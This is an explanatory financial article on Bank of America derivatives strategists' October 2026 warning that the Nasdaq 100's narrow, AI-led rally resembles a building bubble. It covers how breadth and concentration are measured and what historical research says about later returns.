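# Bank of America's October 2026 warning about the narrow rally in the Nasdaq 100

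## What did Bank of America's strategists say?

The Nasdaq 100 is an index of about 100 of the largest non-financial companies listed on the Nasdaq stock exchange. It weights them mainly by market value, so the biggest technology companies move it far more than the smaller members do. Investors usually buy the index through a fund that tracks it. The best known is the Invesco QQQ Trust, an exchange-traded fund that traders call QQQ, its ticker symbol.

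The Nasdaq 100 kept setting records in early October 2026. It reached a new high on Monday, October 5, and the German article *Wall Streets KI-Party* (2026) compared the mood to a party that would not end despite the growing risks. On Tuesday the S&P 500, the broader index of large US companies, reached a record 7,843 points. This was its first all-time high since August, according to *US-Aktienmärkte auf Rekord* (2026), while the Nasdaq 100 extended its run of records. *S&P 500 erreicht neues Allzeithoch* (2026) credited a few technology giants with pushing up both indexes.

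That same Tuesday, October 6, Arjun Goyal, Riddhi Prasad, Benjamin Bowler and colleagues at Bank of America sent out a research note about the rally. They are derivatives strategists, who advise on options and other contracts whose value depends on the price of something else. They linked the rally's narrowness to the way bubbles form and recommended a way to profit if the rally continued.

Bloomberg reported on the note, and translations of its story appeared the next day. The fullest version is *"بنك أوف أمريكا" يرى فقاعة محتملة في أسهم مؤشر "ناسداك 100"* (2026), in the Saudi business daily Al-Eqtisadiah. The Dubai newspaper Al Bayan published another under Bloomberg's byline, *«بنك أوف أمريكا» يحذر من فقاعة محتملة في أسهم «ناسداك 100»* (2026). Sina's *美股科技股泡沫风险升温* (2026) carries a similar account in Chinese from the financial news service Zhitong.

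### The claims in the note

A bubble is a rise in prices beyond what expected profits can justify, followed by a large fall. Economists dispute whether anyone can identify one before prices fall. The usual comparison for technology shares is the dot-com boom. The Nasdaq 100 gained 1,090% between the stock market debut of the browser company Netscape and the index's peak in March 2000, according to figures from Jeff Buchbinder of the brokerage LPL Financial, cited by Fortune (2026). The index then lost most of that gain.

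Breadth is how widely a market's rise is shared among its companies. An index can rise with very little breadth. If a handful of companies make up 40% of an index and rise 10% while all the others fall 2%, the index still gains 2.8%, and the market looks healthy to anyone who watches only the index. One common way to measure breadth is to count how many companies reach new highs along with the index.

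According to press accounts, the Nasdaq 100 was rising strongly on a limited number of AI-related shares, even though bond yields had gone up sharply. Higher yields usually push down the prices of technology shares, because much of their price reflects profits expected many years from now, and those profits are worth less today when safe bonds pay more.

In the sentence that made the headlines, the strategists wrote that low breadth is a classic feature of bubbles as they build and typically persists until they burst.

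That sentence describes what to expect inside a bubble, but a market can be narrow for other reasons, so narrowness alone doesn't show that a market is in a bubble. The second half also makes breadth a poor guide to timing. If narrowness lasts the whole way up, an investor who notices it cannot tell whether the top is a week or two years away.

The strategists addressed their advice to investors who feared missing further gains and lagging behind rivals fully invested in the Nasdaq 100. Fund managers have a practical reason for this fear, because their clients compare results every quarter and may not wait for a bubble to burst. The strategists argued that options are a more efficient tool for these investors than the shares themselves. A call option gives its owner the right to buy an asset at a fixed price until a set date, and if the asset collapses, the owner loses only what the option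 cost. The team said it continued to favour call spreads on QQQ, in which the investor buys one call and sells another with a higher fixed price. Selling the second call makes the trade cheaper but caps the gain.

They added that investors could pay for the bullish position by selling protection against a fall in the Nasdaq 100. According to Al-Eqtisadiah, the income from such sales could cover the whole cost. But sellers of protection have to pay out when the index drops, so investors could lose more than the price of the calls.

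The note also suggested that professional investors arrange options contracts privately with dealers. These contracts would pay out only if the Nasdaq 100 rises while interest rates also keep rising, so they cost less than contracts that require only the Nasdaq 100 to rise.

The strategists also ranked 32 asset classes and sectors using the bank's Bubble Risk Indicator, which scores from 0 to 1 how bubble-like an asset's price movements are. US technology shares ranked first, and oil, health care and South Korean shares were also near the top. South Korea's high rank partly reflects the AI boom, because the chipmakers SK Hynix and Samsung Electronics dominate its market. The boom is harder to link to oil and health care, but the indicator responds to price behaviour in general.

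In June, the Chinese financial journalist Bao Yilong (鲍奕龙) described the indicator in *美银警告：半导体驱动下，纳斯达克已达"泡沫临界点"* (2026) as a price-based tool that combines returns, volatility, momentum and fragility. The Arabic accounts describe the ranking as a measure of speculation and inflated valuations, but the reference to valuations is misleading because the indicator does not use company profits.

### What the reporters added

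The three accounts differ on whether the bank itself said that a few AI-related shares were driving the index. Sina and Al Bayan attribute this point to the bank. Al-Eqtisadiah doesn't attribute it to anyone, and it reads as the reporter's own background, as does the remark that this had raised worries about bubble-like traits in technology shares.

The cautious reading is that the strategists wrote about low breadth and bubbles, and that the description of the rally was Bloomberg's. The strategists would probably not have objected to it, since their team's June note, which Bao covered, named semiconductor companies as the main force behind the Nasdaq's bubble-like behaviour. Micron, AMD and Intel had some of the highest scores.

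Al Bayan omits the point about low breadth lasting until the burst. It warns instead that dependence on a few shares could make the market more fragile if the trend reversed, and later says that wider participation would matter for judging whether the rise could last. Both points are reasonable, but neither appears in the other two accounts, so it would be risky to credit them to the strategists.

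The newspaper also wrongly describes selling protection as a partial hedge against declines, when the seller takes on more of the loss. Sina's version correctly cautions that selling protection can add risk in a large fall and suits investors who can manage complicated options positions. That caution is also missing from the Arabic versions, and Zhitong may have added it.

The reports differ less over the ranking. Al-Eqtisadiah reports that US technology had the highest reading of all, while Sina places it in the highest band.

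### A weekly note for trading clients

Bank of America wrote the note for clients, so the public knows it through these press accounts. It is sell-side research, which banks send to pension funds, hedge funds and other large investors partly in the hope that they will trade through the bank. Økonomisk Ugebrev, a Danish business publication, described an earlier note from the derivatives team as its weekly one, and investingLive (2025) named the team's report series as Global Equity Volatility Insights. Bank of America also deals in the kind of options these notes recommend. That helps explain why its warning about a bubble included a recommended trade, though the advice may still be good.

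The same team had also recommended this kind of trade a year earlier. On October 2, 2025, InvestmentNews' *BofA has options play to bet on tech rally* reported that the strategists were recommending a six-month call spread on QQQ, which would return seven times its price if the fund rose at least 9.4% by late March. Technology shares had gained 45% since early April. Goyal said at the time that "we still see further room for a potential AI bubble to inflate".

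The diagnosis from Bowler's team changed over the following year. In July 2025 the team pointed out that the big technology shares no longer showed a pattern it associates with bubbles, in which shares become more volatile as they rise, according to Morningstar's *Volatility suggests AI is not in a bubble*. In December 2025 it found strain in nuclear and quantum computing shares and in South Korea, but comparatively little in the main AI companies, investingLive reported. By June 2026 the Nasdaq 100 had gained about 32% since the end of March, nearly twice as much as the S&P 500, and its bubble score had reached 0.8. Above that level the team expects larger moves both up and down. By October US technology led the list of 32.

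The team repeatedly recommended the QQQ call spread, both when it thought a bubble had room to grow and when its own indicator gave technology the top score. That makes sense, because a position with a fixed maximum loss should appeal more as a crash becomes more likely. But it also makes the October recommendation weak evidence of how soon the strategists thought the bubble would end.

### No date, and no advice to sell

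The strategists did not, in any of the accounts, predict when the bubble would burst or say outright that it would. Two months earlier, Bowler had said nobody could foresee how the AI bubble would end, as Bao (2026) reported in *美银衍生品部门警告：市场剧烈波动已成常态*. From its reading of history, the team believed that growing bubbles can withstand rising interest rates for a long time, with frequent short plunges along the way. In June, it had said that resilience to bad economic news was typical of a bubble that is still forming. The strategists could therefore read the index's lack of response to bond yields in October as another sign of a bubble rather than as strength.

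The obvious weakness of this reasoning is that shares look bad whatever they do when yields rise, because even not falling is treated as a sign of a bubble. An investor would want other evidence before treating resilience as a warning.

The bank has good reason to be reluctant to name a date, though. In March 2024, its chief investment strategist, Michael Hartnett, listed the narrowness of the gains among the signs of a bubble, along with prices, valuations and the speed of the moves, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Markets Showing Signs of Bubble on Big Tech, Crypto Surge* (2024). The records of October 2026 came more than two and a half years later.

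The derivatives team also did not tell clients to leave the market, and in this it differed from colleagues. After the S&P 500's record of May 29, 2026, Hartnett again pointed to narrow breadth, and Herald Business reported a recommendation to move into long-term bonds and defensive shares before a possible burst. Savita Subramanian, who leads the bank's US equity strategy, advised investors in June to take profits because seven of her ten signals of a falling market had been triggered, according to *Bank of America warnt* (2026). A headline that begins with "Bank of America warns" can therefore refer to quite different advice, depending on whose note the reporter read.

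The derivatives strategists had been more defensive in the summer. In June they recommended pairing the call spreads with a hedge. Clients would buy put options on QQQ, which gain value when it falls, and cover part of the cost by selling similar options on the S&P 500. In August their favourite trade was one that would profit if the S&P 500 fell by December, though they still liked call spreads on the Nasdaq 100 for the longer run. In October, reporters mentioned only selling protection on the Nasdaq 100, not buying it, but they may have left out a hedge when condensing the research note into a few hundred words. As reported, the advice was to keep betting on the rise, with a limit on the loss.

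The accounts also give no figure for how narrow the rally was, a point on which other strategists had already disagreed. Fortune reported in May that Goldman Sachs's Mei considered the 2026 market "far less narrow than the market in 1999-2000".

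## How narrow was the rally?

A company's influence on the Nasdaq 100 depends on its weight, which is its share of the index's total value. If a company with a weight of 8% rises 10%, it adds 0.8% to the index. A company with a weight of 0.5% would have to rise 160% to add as much.

### How Nasdaq sets the weights

The exchange company Nasdaq (2026) first weights each member of the index by market value, which is the share price multiplied by the number of shares, and then limits the largest members. If any company's weight exceeds 24%, Nasdaq caps every company at 20%. If the companies above 4.5% together make up 48% or more of the index, it cuts their combined weight to 40%. Nasdaq checks these limits every quarter and can act between reviews. In December it adds stricter limits for individual securities. If any security exceeds 15%, Nasdaq caps each one at 14%, and if the five largest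 together reach 40%, it reduces their combined weight to 38.5%.

These limits prevent any one company from dominating the index, but they are loose enough that a group of very large companies can still make up nearly half of it.

Nvidia made up nearly 8% of Invesco's QQQ fund in late October 2026 (FitzGerald, 2026, *This Little-Known ETF Owns QQQ's Stocks Without the Big Bet on Nvidia*). Each company would have 1% if all 100 were weighted equally. By late November, the ten largest holdings made up almost half of the fund (Dong, 2026, *QQQ Is Almost Half In 10 Stocks*). The eleventh largest holding on September 30 was SpaceX, at 2.71% (Invesco, 2026, *ETF QQQ quarterly outlook report*).

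These figures measure concentration, the share of the index's value that comes from its largest companies. A concentrated index can still have a broad rally. If all 100 members rise 5%, the rally is as broad as it can be, even if ten of them make up half the index's value. But concentration makes narrow rallies easier, because gains in ten companies can outweigh losses in the other ninety.

SpaceX was in the index partly because Nasdaq changed its rules on May 1, 2026. Previously, a newly listed company normally had to wait at least three full calendar months to join. Under the new "fast entry" rule, Nasdaq ranks a new listing after its seventh trading day. If the company would be among the 40 largest members, it typically joins after 15 trading days, and no other company has to leave.

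Very large companies often sell only a small part of their shares when they list. Nasdaq used to require that at least 10% of a company's shares be available for public trading (the free float). It dropped that minimum and instead counts no more than three times the free float towards a company's weight. Nasdaq's guide to the changes from July gives the example of a company with a 5% float, whose weight would reflect only 15% of its listed value. Once the float passes a third, the whole listed value counts.

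A company's weight can therefore jump without any change in its share price. SpaceX's weight in QQQ averaged 1.23% in the third quarter. Invesco says it rose to 2.71% because the company's free float had grown, reaching nearly 24% by the September review. Funds that track the index had to buy more SpaceX shares, whatever their managers thought of the price.

### Five ways to measure breadth

Suppose an index has ten companies. Two have a weight of 25% each and rise 10%. The other eight have 6.25% each and fall 2%. The two large companies add 5 percentage points to the index, the eight small ones subtract 1, and the index gains 4%.

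An equal-weighted index gives every company the same weight, whatever its size. With the same ten companies, it gains only 0.4%, because two gains of 10% barely exceed eight losses of 2%.

| Measure | Result in the example |
|---|---|
| Weighted index | +4% |
| Equal-weighted index | +0.4% |
| Gap between the two | 3.6 percentage points |
| Rising minus falling companies | 2 − 8 = −6 |
| Contribution of the two largest | 5 points, more than the whole gain |

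Nasdaq's limits would not allow a weight of 25% for long, but the arithmetic is the same with smaller weights.

The **advance-decline line** is a running total of the number of shares that rose each day minus the number that fell. A falling line means that most shares are going down. The line doesn't measure the size of the moves, so a gain of 0.1% counts as much as one of 12%.

Counts of **new highs and new lows** compare each share with its own prices over the past year. They identify extremes but exclude a share that has recovered most of a large loss or trades 1% below its high.

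Analysts also measure the **percentage of companies trading above their average price** over the past 50 or 200 trading days. The 50-day figure covers a little over two months and changes quickly, while the 200-day figure shows the longer trend. Both record only whether a stock is above its average, not by how much. If many stocks are just above their averages, a small fall in the market can push most of them below at once.

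The gap between the weighted and equal-weighted indexes reflects how far shares move, but it can still be misleading. An equal-weighted index puts more money into smaller companies, and often into different industries, so anything that hurts those industries widens the gap even if the largest companies are doing nothing unusual.

Finally, a company's **contribution** is its weight in the index multiplied by its share price gain. This is the most direct test of whether a few companies drove a rally, but very large companies contribute a lot even when all stocks rise. A large contribution is a sign of a narrow rally only if the other stocks contributed little or fell.

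### From September 21 to October 7

The Nasdaq Composite, a broader index of nearly all the shares listed on Nasdaq, rose 2.3% on September 21 to close at a record 27,122.09. Intel rose 12.1%, Meta 11.4%, AMD 10% and Nvidia 2.3%, according to The Brussels Times' *Nasdaq surges to a new record as AI stocks drive Wall Street* (2026). AI companies clearly led, but these figures don't show how many other shares rose.

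More shares on the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) were at one-year lows than at one-year highs that day. MarketWatch's *The stock market is anything but normal right now* (2026) reported that new lows had outnumbered new highs there for 23 sessions in a row through September 30, the longest run since October 2023. The exchange's advance-decline line was falling too. These figures are useful for judging the wider market but of very little use for judging the Nasdaq 100, because its members must have their main US listing on Nasdaq.

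Kawa (2026), in *From p(doom) to p(boom)*, reported that the S&P 500 changed by less than a thousandth of a percent the day after the record, and that falling shares only just outnumbered rising ones. One such day proves little, but it illustrates that the weakness, which built up over weeks, was not visible in every session.

The rally was very narrow by the start of October. About 80% of the companies in the S&P 500 had recently traded below their 50-day averages and about 60% below their 200-day averages, according to MarketWatch. The index was just short of its record, while its equal-weighted version was about 6% below the high it had set in September. The gap between funds tracking the two versions was among the widest since the early 2000s. Technology was the only S&P 500 sector that rose in September.

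Counts for the whole US market were similar. Only 23.2% of stocks were above their 50-day averages at the low point on October 1, and 27.9% were at the close on October 2, according to *Weak Jobs Report Pulls the Stock Market From Oversold's Edge* (Duru, 2026). The proportion above their 200-day averages was 43.2%, after a low for the year earlier in the week. The Nasdaq Composite briefly reached an all-time high on October 2.

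Gains were also narrow when measured by points contributed to the S&P 500 that week. The index lost 20.69 points, or 0.27%. Technology companies added 40.87 points, including 24.99 from Nvidia, according to *Beneath the Index* in the newsletter Der Stieg (2026). The other sectors together took away about 62 points. The chip equipment makers Applied Materials and Lam Research each rose more than twice as much as Nvidia, which gained 3.95%, but they added less than 5 points each because they are much smaller.

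It is less clear how narrow the rally was in the days around Bank of America's note. On Monday, October 5, the Nasdaq 100 set a record and the Nasdaq Composite rose 1.1% to 27,477. Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Hits New Highs on AI Boom Optimism* called this a "broad-based rally" but gave no count of rising and falling shares. The Dow Jones Industrial Average gained only 0.2%, and Intel fell 2.6%.

Nvidia rose 2.1% that Monday and SpaceX rose 7.6%. With the weights given above, Nvidia would have added about 0.17 percentage points to the Nasdaq 100 and SpaceX about 0.21. These are estimates because the weights come from other days. SpaceX probably added more to the index that day than Nvidia did, with about a third of Nvidia's weight. SpaceX's weight had more than doubled at the September review.

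On Tuesday the S&P 500 reached its own record, but only 24 of its 500 companies (under 5%) hit highs for the year, according to Marketplace's *As AI soars, other companies show signs of struggle* (2026). This is the best single figure for how few companies took part in the October records, but it covers the S&P 500 rather than the Nasdaq 100 and leaves out companies that rose strongly without reaching a new high.

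The week was better for other companies. The S&P 500 gained 88.82 points, or 1.15%, in the five days to October 9, and Der Stieg described a broad rally that outweighed a drag from technology. The sector that sells non-essential consumer goods and services contributed the most, at 21.41 points. But this sector usually includes Amazon, which alone added 12.36 points. Microsoft added 14.58 and the software company Palantir 5.56. Three companies with large AI businesses therefore supplied more than a third of the index's gain, even though the rally looked broad by sector.

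### Why other companies fell behind

Part of the gap came from interest rates. Federal Reserve chair Kevin Warsh strongly suggested in August that rates would go up. After that, companies outside technology started to struggle, Matthew Paniati of Capital Advisors Group told Marketplace. The Fed raised its target rate by a quarter of a percentage point in September, its first increase in three years. By October 5, the yield on ten-year US government bonds had reached 5.309%.

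Higher mortgage rates hurt companies that depend on the housing market, and expensive diesel raised costs for others. Shares in the homebuilder Lennar had fallen 27% since the start of the year, those in the delivery company DoorDash 13% and those in the meat producer Tyson Foods 11%. Meanwhile, investment in AI continued as before.

Higher yields usually hurt technology shares too, but this time they hurt smaller companies more. Small companies tend to be more sensitive to higher borrowing costs. Jonathan Krinsky, a strategist at the brokerage BTIG, showed MarketWatch that QQQ's gains relative to a fund of small US companies had closely tracked bond yields over the summer.

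A wide gap between AI companies and the rest can open because investors are paying too much for AI shares or because expensive credit has made the other companies worth less. The breadth figures look the same in both cases. The fall in the equal-weighted S&P 500 suggests that expensive credit caused at least part of the gap, since a bubble in AI shares would not by itself make homebuilders' shares fall.

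### How much of this applies to the Nasdaq 100?

Most of the counts above cover the S&P 500 or the whole US market. The S&P 500 and the Nasdaq 100 share their biggest companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon, so evidence that these companies held up the S&P 500 is reasonable evidence that they held up the Nasdaq 100 too.

Much of the weakness in the S&P 500 was in companies sensitive to interest rates, which are less common in the Nasdaq 100. The Nasdaq 100 contains no banks, and technology made up 66.61% of QQQ on average in the third quarter, against 44.26% of the S&P 500, according to Invesco. A figure such as "80% of companies below their 50-day average" may therefore overstate how weak the typical Nasdaq 100 company was.

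The only direct count comes from September 9, shortly before the record highs, when QQQ, the fund that tracks the index, was a little more than 4% below its high. Fewer than 40% of Nasdaq 100 companies were trading above their 50-day averages that day, but about 58% were above their 200-day averages, according to SentimenTrader's *QQQ's breadth is weakening* (2026). Recent breadth was therefore poor, but most companies were still in a long-term uptrend. Three weeks later, only about 40% of S&P 500 companies were in a long-term uptrend.

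Third-quarter returns are also strong, direct evidence of a narrow market within the Nasdaq 100 itself. QQQ gained 0.53%, while the "Magnificent Seven" (Nvidia, Apple, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, Alphabet and Tesla) gained 11.10% as a group, though Alphabet and Tesla fell. If the seven made up 40% of the fund, a share assumed only for this calculation, the other holdings together must have lost about 6.5%. A lower share would imply a smaller loss, but still a loss.

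All of the quarter's gain came in September. The Nasdaq 100 returned 3.30% that month, with Intel, AMD and Meta among its strongest members, while the S&P 500 lost 0.35%, according to Invesco's *Insight Nasdaq 100 Index Commentary* (2026). QQQ must have lost nearly 3% over July and August.

Some of the quarter's worst performers, though, were suppliers to the AI boom, so the index did not divide neatly into AI companies that rose and other companies that fell. KLA, which makes equipment for inspecting chips, lost 35.32%, and the storage company Western Digital lost 28.83%. Technology shares returned more than 6.6% in the S&P 500 but only 2.38% in QQQ, partly because QQQ held more of the losers. The winners were not all giants either. The three best performers, each with a gain of more than 55%, were Strategy, which is known for its bitcoin holdings; Palantir; and Workday, which makes office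 software.

Press reports that a few AI-related shares drove the index are therefore fair for the third quarter, especially September. They are less certain for the first week of October, when there is little evidence specific to the Nasdaq 100 and some of the gains in the wider market were spreading.

The narrowness that worried analysts in October was also recent, having developed in about two months. The Magnificent Seven had done worse than the S&P 500 in the first half of 2026, and Paniati recalled that smaller companies had been performing well and catching up a few months earlier. The typical company did not do badly over the whole year. When Dong compared them in late November, a fund that caps each of its Nasdaq holdings at 1% was ahead of QQQ for 2026, though AI shares had by then fallen from their peak.

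## Does a narrow rally forecast a crash?

Bank of America's strategists wrote that bubbles tend to be narrow while they build and typically stay narrow until they burst. That is slightly different from what an investor in October 2026 needed to know, which was how likely a crash was given that the rally was narrow.

### How many narrow rallies are bubbles?

Almost every bubble could be narrow even if most narrow rallies were harmless. Some invented numbers make this clearer. Suppose that 15% of strong rallies are bubbles, that 80% of bubbles are narrow, and that 25% of all other strong rallies are narrow too. Out of 400 strong rallies, the split would be:

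| | Narrow | Broad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bubbles | 48 | 12 | 60 |
| Other rallies | 85 | 255 | 340 |
| All rallies | 133 | 267 | 400 |

In the example, 48 of the 133 narrow rallies are bubbles, so learning that a rally is narrow raises the probability of a bubble from 15% to about 36%. An investor would be unwise to ignore that increase, but almost two in three of these narrow rallies are not bubbles.

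The calculation is an application of Bayes' rule:

P(bubble | narrow) = (0.80 × 0.15) / (0.80 × 0.15 + 0.25 × 0.85) = 0.12 / 0.3325 ≈ 0.36

The strategists' claim that bubbles are narrow concerns only the 80% figure. The other two numbers matter just as much and are harder to estimate. If half of ordinary rallies are narrow, the probability that a narrow rally is a bubble drops to 22%. If only 5% of strong rallies are bubbles, it drops to 14%.

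The claim that a bubble stays narrow until it bursts doesn't help investors predict when it will burst. If the claim is right, a rally that broadens without falling was probably not a bubble, but investors learn this late. Breadth can also improve because the leading stocks are collapsing. In the year after the technology bubble burst in March 2000, for example, the Nasdaq Composite lost about 60% while utility shares gained 25%.

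### Four bubbles

The US market peaked on September 3, 1929, seven weeks before the panic of Black Thursday. Hartnett, Shelekhin and colleagues (2026) write in *Post-bubble* that utilities, telephone companies, industrial companies and banks had led the boom, while railway shares lagged. Utilities show how late the gains can come. Greenwood, Shleifer and You (2018) calculated in *Bubbles for Fama* that by July 1929 utilities had beaten the rest of the market by more than 100 percentage points in two years. Utilities rose another 11% in the next two months and then fell 53%. The Dow Jones Industrial Average eventually lost 89%.

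In the early 1970s, investors crowded into about 50 large growth companies, the "Nifty Fifty". According to Axios' *S&P 500's era of hot returns is over, Goldman says* (2024), these included IBM, Eastman Kodak and Xerox, and the stock market did poorly for the rest of the decade. The S&P 500 lost almost half its value in the bear market of 1973–74.

Japan is a weaker example of a narrow rally before a crash than strategists usually suggest. Its main index, the Nikkei 225, peaked in the last days of 1989 and had lost more than 60% by August 1992, so few people dispute that this was a bubble. It is less clear that the rally was narrow. Bank of America includes 1980s Japan in its history of concentrated markets, but Jackson (2026), in *AI mega-IPOs could push US market concentration past every bubble*, notes that the bank measured Japan's share of a world index. That share reflects the size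 of the whole Japanese market, so it would have been just as high if every Japanese company had risen equally.

Greenwood and colleagues' data contain a hint that Japan's boom was fairly broad. They looked for sectors abroad that had doubled in two years and beaten their local market by 100 percentage points, and found only one in Japan between 1987 and 2012.

The Nasdaq bubble is the clearest example of a narrow rally and of how long one can last. The New York Stock Exchange's advance-decline line peaked in April 1998. The Nasdaq Composite then more than doubled before peaking in March 2000. By October 2002 it had fallen about 78%, and the S&P 500 had fallen about 49%. An investor who sold when breadth first weakened would have avoided the crash but missed almost two years of gains.

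### Narrow rallies that continued

In April 2020, soon after the pandemic crash, the S&P 500 was 17% below its record, but its median company was 28% below its own. David Kostin, then Goldman Sachs's chief US equity strategist, wrote that narrow breadth "is always resolved the same way". He argued that the few leaders eventually fail to earn enough to justify their prices, and a large fall follows, according to investingLive's *Goldman Sachs on the US stock market rally* (2020).

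The S&P 500 was back at a record by August 2020 and kept rising through 2021. It fell about 25% in 2022, but that is weak evidence for Kostin's forecast, because a forecast that allows two years for a fall is very hard to get wrong.

Goldman was also unlucky with a more reassuring call. In early February 2020, Kostin's team had played down the dominance of the largest technology companies, according to Bloomberg's *Goldman Says Narrow Breadth in S&P 500 a Bad Sign for Stocks* (2020). The market lost a third of its value within weeks. Nobody could have predicted the pandemic from market breadth, and for the same reason breadth shouldn't get credit for predicting falls with outside causes.

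The next very narrow rally came in 2023. Ben Snider, another Goldman strategist, measures breadth by comparing how far the S&P 500 is from its 52-week high with how far the median company is from its own. Cingari (2026) reported in *S&P 500 Hasn't Looked This Unbalanced Since The Dot-Com Bubble, Goldman Warns* that only mid-2023 had a comparably narrow reading between the dot-com bubble and April 2026.

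No crash followed. The S&P 500 gained 24% in 2023 and another 26% in 2024 up to late November. The rally had also broadened by then. The Magnificent Seven had returned 41% for the year and the other 493 companies 18%, according to Nathan and Grimberg (2024) in *Market Concentration*.

### Hartnett's warning of May 2026

The best-known breadth warning of 2026 also came from Bank of America, four months before the derivatives team's October note. On May 29, Hartnett and colleagues pointed out that the S&P 500 was at a record while just 21 of its companies, about 4%, were making new highs, compared with 20 at the market's peak in March 2000. They also counted 222 companies more than 20% below their highs, including 109 down more than 40%.

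The team sent the note before trading opened. The S&P 500 set another record that day with 20 companies at all-time highs, and 13 of them had a direct connection to AI, Herald Business reported.

The comparison between 21 and 20 covers only two days. To judge whether it points to a crash, an investor would need to know how often the S&P 500 has set a record with so few companies at new highs, and what happened next each time. If there have been fifty such days, March 2000 shows what happened after only one of them.

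Hartnett's team expected central banks and the bond market to end the speculation, but said this was "not happening yet". They still advised taking profits in June. Two weeks earlier, Hartnett had named early June as the time to trim holdings, according to Briefs (2026).

The S&P 500 closed at 7,580.06 on May 29, Moneywise reported. It set another record in August and reached 7,843 on October 6, up 3.5% from May 29. The Nasdaq Composite and the Nasdaq 100 also set records in September and October. Selling in early June had therefore been premature, though it cost owners of the S&P 500 little. Long-term bonds, which the team recommended for the period after a bubble, were not a good place to keep the money in the meantime, because yields rose sharply before October and bond prices fall when yields rise.

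Hartnett had warned of a collapse too early before. In June 2023, with the S&P 500 at about 4,426, he compared the market to 2000 and 2008 and expected a "big rally before big collapse". He saw room for the index to gain at most 150 points or lose 300 by early September, according to Bloomberg's *BofA’s Hartnett Sees Big US Stock Rally Followed by Big Collapse*. The index passed 6,000 the following year. But Hartnett had correctly predicted the market's fall in 2022, so his record is mixed.

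His team also treats very wide participation as a warning. The bank's Bull & Bear Indicator, which measures investor optimism, includes the share of national stock indexes trading above both their 50-day and 200-day averages. A share above 88% counts as a sell signal, according to Bloomberg's *BofA's Hartnett Says Stock Rally Is Moving Closer to Sell Signal*. The May 2026 note described this measure as rising towards "overbought".

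So the same note treated both the small number of American companies at new highs and the strength of many of the world's indexes as bad signs for shares. These views are compatible, because narrow leadership can make a market fragile, while enthusiasm across the world can mean that most potential buyers have already bought. But an investor who accepts both will rarely find a market that looks safe.

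The Bull & Bear Indicator as a whole had given 17 sell signals since 2002. *BofA's Hartnett sees sell signal for risk assets* (2026) reported that global shares lost an average of 2–3% in the two to three months after a signal. Shares fell after about 60% of the signals, and the worst falls reached 15–20%, but the average loss was too small to count as a crash.

Other parts of the bank read the same market differently. On May 18, its wealth management arm, Merrill (2026), listed "improving market breadth" among its reasons to favour US shares. Two weeks later, Merrill calculated that five AI-oriented companies had produced about half of the S&P 500's gain for the year, and advised clients to "stay the course". The Miami Herald's *Bank of America issues blunt warning to Wall Street on stock market* reports that at the start of May the bank named narrow participation as a risk investors were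 underpricing, while one of its models implied a 13% gain over 12 months.

### Research on breadth and later returns

Much of the systematic work on breadth comes from Goldman Sachs. Kostin's team wrote in 2020 that sharp declines in breadth had often come before large market falls. Its examples were the recessions of 1990 and 2008, the technology bubble, and the economic slowdowns of 2011 and 2016.

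The S&P 500 lost about half its value in two of these cases, 2000–02 and 2007–09, but a fifth or less around 1990, 2011 and 2016. Like the October sentence about bubbles, the list includes only periods that went badly, so it doesn't show how many narrow markets ended well. The team did add that narrow breadth "can last for extended periods", which agrees with Bank of America's view.

In 2026, Snider again linked narrowing breadth to a higher risk of a fall over the next 6 to 12 months. At the end of April, the S&P 500 was at a record, while its median company was 13% below its high. Yet he kept a year-end target of 7,600, about 5% above the index's level at the time, because he expected profits to keep growing. The index had passed that target by October.

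Goldman also studied momentum, the tendency of rising shares to keep rising. A momentum strategy buys recent winners and bets against recent losers, so it does well when a few leaders pull away from the rest. According to Awesome Capital (2026), the strategy had gained 20% or more within three months in 11 periods since 1980. In most of them, the gains continued for about another month and then reversed.

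ANI also reported that the S&P 500's later returns tended to be below average after episodes that occurred when the index was near a record. Below-average returns can still be gains, since Goldman puts the long-run average at 11% a year. The 11 episodes are too few to say much about the subset that occurred near market highs.

Momentum can reverse because the leaders fall or because the laggards catch up. Goldman Sachs examined 26 reversals since 1930 in which the momentum strategy lost at least 20 percentage points in three months. The laggards rose in every one, and Snider concluded that laggards catch up much more often than leaders fall back.

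This is good for investors who own the laggards, but Nasdaq 100 investors mostly own the leaders. The rise of utilities in 2000, for example, didn't help people who held Cisco.

### Research on concentration

Concentration is easier to study over long periods than breadth because measuring it requires only each company's market value. Goldman Sachs found seven episodes of extreme concentration over the past century. In the 12 months after concentration peaked, the S&P 500 rose more often than it fell.

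The individual cases vary a lot. In 1973 and 2000, concentration peaked at the end of a bull market, and a recession began within about a year. In 1932, it peaked at the bottom of a slump. Share prices kept rising for a long time after the 1964 peak, and the market recovered strongly after the 2009 and 2020 peaks. Investors can identify a peak only after it has passed, so even a perfect pattern would be hard to trade on.

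Kostin later said, in an interview for Nathan and Grimberg's November 2024 report, that concentration was related to the S&P 500's return over the next ten years, but not over the next week, month, six months or year. His model forecast an average return of 3% a year for the coming decade, compared with 7% if he left concentration out. Over ten years, $100 would grow to about $134 at 3% and about $197 at 7%.

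Both forecasts have wide ranges. The one that includes market concentration runs from a loss of 1% a year to a gain of 7%, and the one that leaves it out runs from a gain of 3% to 11%. They also rest on less evidence than they seem to, because Kostin had about a century of data, which contains only about ten decades that do not overlap.

The S&P 500 has already made most of the ten-year gain that the model predicted. The index was around 6,000 in November 2024, and growth of 3% a year, ignoring dividends, would take it to about 8,060 in late 2034. It had reached 7,843 by October 2026. If Kostin's average forecast is right, the index will rise only about 3% in total over the next eight years.

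Owen Lamont, a portfolio manager at Acadian Asset Management and a former finance professor, told Nathan and Grimberg that worries about concentration were "totally overblown". In the mid-1950s, IBM, AT&T and General Motors made up about 28% of the US market, yet that market was arguably safer and less volatile than today's. He saw no strong link between concentration and later returns, and blamed the losses after the late 1990s on high prices.

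Lamont also cited the 1984 breakup of AT&T, which split one telephone company into eight. Concentration fell immediately, but the market did not become safer, because a single monopoly is probably less risky to own than several competitors.

Kostin answered that valuation explains less than 10% of the variation in concentration, so concentration cannot merely be a stand-in for high prices. That is a fair reply, but it does not show that concentration causes low returns, and Kostin himself gave high valuations as one of the main reasons for the link between the two.

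Lamont became much more worried in June 2026, though not about concentration. He looks for four signs of a bubble, and market breadth is not one of them. The signs are overvaluation, bubble beliefs among investors, companies issuing shares, and money flowing in from investors. In February, only share issuance was missing, but by June SpaceX was going public and Anthropic and OpenAI had filed to follow, according to *The economist who said ‘no bubble’ just sounded the alarm* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

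Dispersion, or how differently individual shares perform in the same month, alarmed him most. His measure for the world market averaged 7.6% from 1995 onwards. It reached 15.0% in April 2026 and 15.6% in May. Only December 1999 and February 2000 had higher readings.

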